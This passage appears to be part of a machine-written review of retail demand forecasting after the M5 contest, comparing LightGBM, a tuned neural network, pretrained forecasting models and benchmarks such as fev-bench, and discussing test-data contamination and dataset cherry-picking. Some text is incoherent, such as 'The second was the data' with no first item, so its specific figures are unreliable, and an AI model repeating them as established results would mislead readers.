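|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 4 | 0.697 | 0.709 | **0.658** |
| Favorita | 4 | 0.448 | 0.428 | **0.403** |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 4 | 0.494 | 0.490 | **0.469** |
| Dominick's, cheese | 6 | 0.532 | 0.502 | **0.477** |
| Dominick's, bottled juice | 6 | 0.581 | 0.575 | **0.551** |
| Dominick's, painkillers | 6 | 0.702 | 0.699 | **0.687** |
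| Dominick's, frozen entrées | 6 | 0.338 | 0.357 | **0.332** |
| Dominick's, soft drinks | 6 | 0.680 | 0.705 | **0.650** |
| Dominick's, snack crackers | 6 | **0.778** | 0.893 | 0.790 |

(The last Favorita figure follows from the scores at each level.)

LightGBM beat the world model on four of the nine datasets and lost on five, mostly by small margins. Nearly all the M5's leaders used LightGBM, but a well-tuned network seems to be about as good on these data. Averaging the two gave the lowest error on eight of the nine datasets, which is better support for combining forecasts than the M5's own benchmarks provide. On the final months of data, which Iyer and Dabbeeru had kept back, the average came first on only three of the eight datasets with such periods, though it never came last. On the M5's official test period, LightGBM came first with an error of 0.551, against 0.565 for the average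 and 0.643 for the world model. Those 28 days alone would support a different conclusion from the four earlier periods.

Only four companies supplied the nine datasets, and six of the datasets came from Dominick's, so those six rows are closer to one case than to six. Iyer and Dabbeeru chose four of the Dominick's categories because an untuned version of their network had done badly on them compared with LightGBM. This makes the network's results more impressive, but it also makes the table a less typical sample of grocery data.

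They also tested whether a retailer could reuse model settings tuned on the M5, such as the number of trees and leaves. LightGBM scored 0.450 on Favorita's sales with settings tuned on the M5 and 0.448 with settings tuned on Favorita. This was only one transfer, from Walmart to Favorita, but it suggests that little of the tuning was specific to Walmart.

The second was the data. When they trained LightGBM on the M5 and Favorita together, its error on the M5 rose from 0.697 to 0.851. On Dominick's painkillers, adding the other five categories and the breakfast products raised its error from 0.702 to 0.916. Across all the datasets, this kind of pooling never lowered either model's error by more than 0.003. Hobor and colleagues also got slightly better results by training a separate model for each product group, and the M5 winner never combined data from different stores. Cross-learning worked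 in all three cases, but within fairly narrow groups of products.

LightGBM was less accurate on products that were missing from its training data. The M5 could not have revealed this weakness, since every product in its test period also appeared in the training data. Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the products out of training and then used the models to forecast them from their recent sales. On the breakfast data, LightGBM's error on these products rose from 0.532 to 0.843, and it predicted only 66% of actual sales. The world model's error rose only from 0.538 to 0.546.

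Most of the extra error on new products came from the product label, a feature that identifies each item, because the new products' labels were not in LightGBM's training data. Without the label, its error on these products was 0.603. But removing the label made forecasts worse for products that were in the training data, on all five datasets where Iyer and Dabbeeru tried it. A chain that often changes its range and copies an M5 solution without retraining it for new items could therefore run short of those items.

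### The M4 and energy contests

Outside retail, boosted trees have a less consistent record. In the M4, the runner-up used them only to weight statistical forecasts. Standard machine-learning methods did badly when entrants had not adapted them to time series. The two leading entries were comparatively weaker on daily and weekly series, the kind that Kaggle's contests use. Fry and Brundage, the Google forecasters, suspected that pure machine learning did poorly because the M4 data included no prices, events or hierarchy.

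In the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions of 2014 and 2017, which Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed, statistical methods won the contests on electricity demand, but machine learning did better on wind and solar power. The reason seems to be that electricity demand has strong seasons and a well-understood link to temperature, while wind and solar output is intermittent and more weakly related to the available explanatory data. An analyst who knows that cold evenings raise demand can write that into a regression, which leaves less for a flexible method to add. Bojer and Meldgaard offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits the retail evidence, since daily product sales are also noisy and respond to prices and events in ways that are hard to specify in advance.

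Neural networks did best in the Wikipedia contest. It had a very large number of series and no useful explanatory data, so tree-based methods had little to work with beyond the page views.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Since the M5, developers have introduced a new kind of global method called a pretrained forecasting model. This is a large neural network that they train once, on series from many fields. A user gives it the history of a new series and gets a forecast without training anything, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. A supermarket could use such a model immediately, without designing features or tuning settings.

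*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with older methods on 100 tasks from 96 datasets. The tasks cover seven fields, including energy, health and economics, and 20 are in retail. Three of the retail tasks use M5 sales by day, week and month. Tasks on small datasets have up to 20 test periods each, but the M5 tasks have only one.

Their main summary is the skill score. If $E_r$ is a model's error on task $r$ and $B_r$ is the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same task, the score over $R$ tasks is

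$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

A score of 30% means the model's error is typically 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The score is calculated by multiplying the ratios instead of adding them, so halving the error on one task exactly offsets doubling it on another. The table also gives the win rate, which is how often a model beats another model picked at random on a task picked at random. These figures are for forecasts that give a single number.

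| Method | Skill score | Win rate | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 87.2% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2% | 76.1% | 1.9 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 30.0% | 77.0% | 0.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 26.5% | 61.3% | 0.3 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7% | 52.4% | 29.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 20.5% | 45.7% | 828.8 |
| Average of statistical methods | 16.4% | 47.7% | 146.9 |
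| Seasonal naive | 0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |

The scores imply that CatBoost's typical error was about 9% lower than the statistical average's. Boosted trees therefore kept an advantage across many fields, though a smaller one than the M5 winner had over ES_bu. Chronos-2's typical error was about 15% lower than CatBoost's. The pretrained models had a larger lead on quantile forecasts. On those forecasts, the statistical average beat other models more often than CatBoost did, although CatBoost had a slightly higher skill score.

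Shchur and Ansari also helped to build Chronos-2, so they have an interest in the result, but the other pretrained models beat CatBoost too. A fairer objection is that nobody can spend months designing features for tree models on each of 100 tasks, as M5 entrants did for one. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method performs with little work on each task. That may be the more useful measure for a company with a small team, and tree models used to have the advantage on it.

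Explanatory data still improved Chronos-2's forecasts. On the 42 tasks that supply variables such as prices or holidays over time, its skill score for quantile forecasts was 47.0% with those variables and 40.9% without them. Most of the other pretrained models ignore such data. An older benchmark, *GIFT-Eval* (2024), can't be used to test for this weakness because none of its 97 tasks includes explanatory variables. Only four of its 55 datasets come from retail.

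On Iyer and Dabbeeru's nine retail datasets, where the plan was known, tuned models still beat all three pretrained models tested: TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, a model from October 2026 that can read future prices. Adding TimesFM to the average of LightGBM and the world model reduced the error for single products in single stores on six of the nine datasets. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test Chronos-2, the leader on the broader benchmark, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that a pretrained model is now a better starting point than exponential smoothing for many tasks, but that a retailer with good promotion data can still gain from training its own model.

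*AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with the M5 winner. Its model contains several specialised sub-networks and learns which to use for a given series, depending on features such as trend and seasonality. Without any training on Walmart's sales, it scored 0.613 on the official test period, 9% better than ES_bu, and beat ES_bu at all 12 levels. In 2020 that would have placed it between 107th and 250th out of 5,507 teams. After further training on the M5's past sales, with the day of the week as the only extra information, it scored 0.506, compared with the M5 winner's 0.520.

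The improvement came from forecasts for single products in single stores, where chance had seemed to leave little room for it. The retrained model scored 0.765 at this level, compared with 0.875 for the best of the M5's top 50 and 0.884 for the winner. This is more surprising because Wang and colleagues trained the model to minimise absolute error, which favours forecasts of zero for slow sellers, while the M5 score uses squared error. Iyer and Dabbeeru had this problem with TimesFM, whose median forecasts added up to far less than Walmart's actual sales. However, the test sales had been public for nearly six years when Wang and colleagues used them, whereas the M5 entrants had to submit forecasts without seeing them. If the product-level score holds in other months, single products are much more predictable than the M5 results suggested.

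### When a model has already seen the answers

Keeping the M5 out of the training data was an unusual precaution. Wang and colleagues say that many recent pretrained models were trained on the M5, so they declined to compare those models' scores with their own zero-shot score.

The M5's entrants could not have trained on the test sales, but anyone can now download the complete file. A model that has trained on it may reproduce sales that it is supposed to predict, and a small amount of recall is enough to distort a ranking. Suppose a model's squared error is the same every day, and it then recalls 7 of the 28 test days perfectly. Its average squared error falls by a quarter, and its RMSSE falls by

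$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{21}{28}}\approx 13\%$$

That is more than half of the M5 winner's lead over ES_bu, without any gain in forecasting ability.

Shchur and colleagues distinguish this from a milder problem, in which the model was trained on only the earlier part of the series. It can't have memorized the values it is tested on, but because it was trained on the same series, its score is a poor guide to how accurately it would forecast sales for a retailer whose data it wasn't trained on.

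Shchur and colleagues' benchmark relies on developers to declare which datasets they trained their models on. Moirai-2.0 had trained on data from 28% of the tasks, TimesFM-2.5 on 10% and Chronos-2 on none. Where a model has trained on a task's data, the benchmark replaces its result with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that had trained on none of the tasks. Shchur and colleagues also repeated the ranking without Moirai-2.0 and without the ten tasks that any other model had trained on, and the order of the remaining models did not change.

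These rules do not count training on the same data at a different frequency as an overlap. A model could train on weekly M5 totals and then be tested on the daily M5 task without declaring an overlap, even though the weekly totals show how much each product sold in the test period. Outsiders also cannot easily check a developer's declaration, because detecting whether a network has trained on a particular set of numbers is an unsolved problem.

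Withholding the test data, as Kaggle does, avoids the problem but works only once per dataset. The other safe option is to collect forecasts before the events happen. Shchur and colleagues point to two projects from 2026 that do this, but note that researchers have to wait months for a result.

### How the choice of datasets picks the winner

A benchmark with many datasets can still mislead if researchers report results on only some of them. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on 13 datasets that included the M5, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

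Depending on which four datasets were chosen, a number the researchers describe as typical for published studies, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, 12 methods could reach the top three, and with six datasets, ten still could. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%.

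Exponential smoothing and the neural network N-HiTS had the best median ranks over the full collection. Exponential smoothing was steadier, while N-HiTS fell as low as tenth on some datasets. Informer, another neural network, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth, but a careful choice of five datasets could make it look like the best method.

These percentages show what an author could achieve by deliberately picking favourable datasets, not how often an honest choice misleads. Some of the 13 datasets also share a source, since the monthly, quarterly and yearly parts of the M3 and the M4 count separately. Roque and colleagues included no boosted trees, and they measured error with sMAPE, which rewards forecasts of zero on data like the M5's. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether exponential smoothing would beat LightGBM at forecasting a shop's sales. Their finding about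 selection applies more widely, because it requires only that methods' strengths differ between datasets.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately bad "new method" for classifying series rather than forecasting them. The method discarded the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It beat the standard approach on all 20 datasets chosen for the report, and only the results on the full archive showed that it was useless.

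A single dataset can favour one method even if nobody chose it for that reason, and nobody has suggested that the M5's organisers chose Walmart to favour a method. The 2014 contest on Walmart's weekly sales would have led a reader to choose exponential smoothing, and the Wikipedia contest would have led them to choose neural networks.

### Which findings carried over

| M5 finding | Results on other data |
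|---|---|
| **Repeated** | |
| Boosted trees are among the best methods for detailed shop sales | Joint or sole winners at Rossmann and Favorita; ahead of networks at the south-east European retailer; level with a tuned network in Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests |
| Learning from many series helps | All six Kaggle winners did it, though adding other retailers' data usually made forecasts worse |
| Events and promotions known in advance help | Most Kaggle contests that supplied them; Chronos-2 across 42 tasks |
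| Averaging different models helps | All six Kaggle winners; eight of nine datasets in Iyer and Dabbeeru's main test |
| **Varied** | |
| Trees beat neural networks | Networks won the Wikipedia contest, and pretrained networks lead across fields |
| Complex methods beat simple ones by a wide margin | Statistical methods won at Walmart in 2014 and on electricity demand |
| **Not tested** | |
| The winner's 220-model design | No run on another retailer's sales in any of these studies |
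| Multipliers that correct the overall level of sales | No controlled test at another retailer in any of these studies |

The findings that recurred are about types of method, and they come mostly from retail. The 22.4% lead over ES_bu is one entry's result, so even a chain whose data favour boosted trees has no measurement of how much it would gain from using them.
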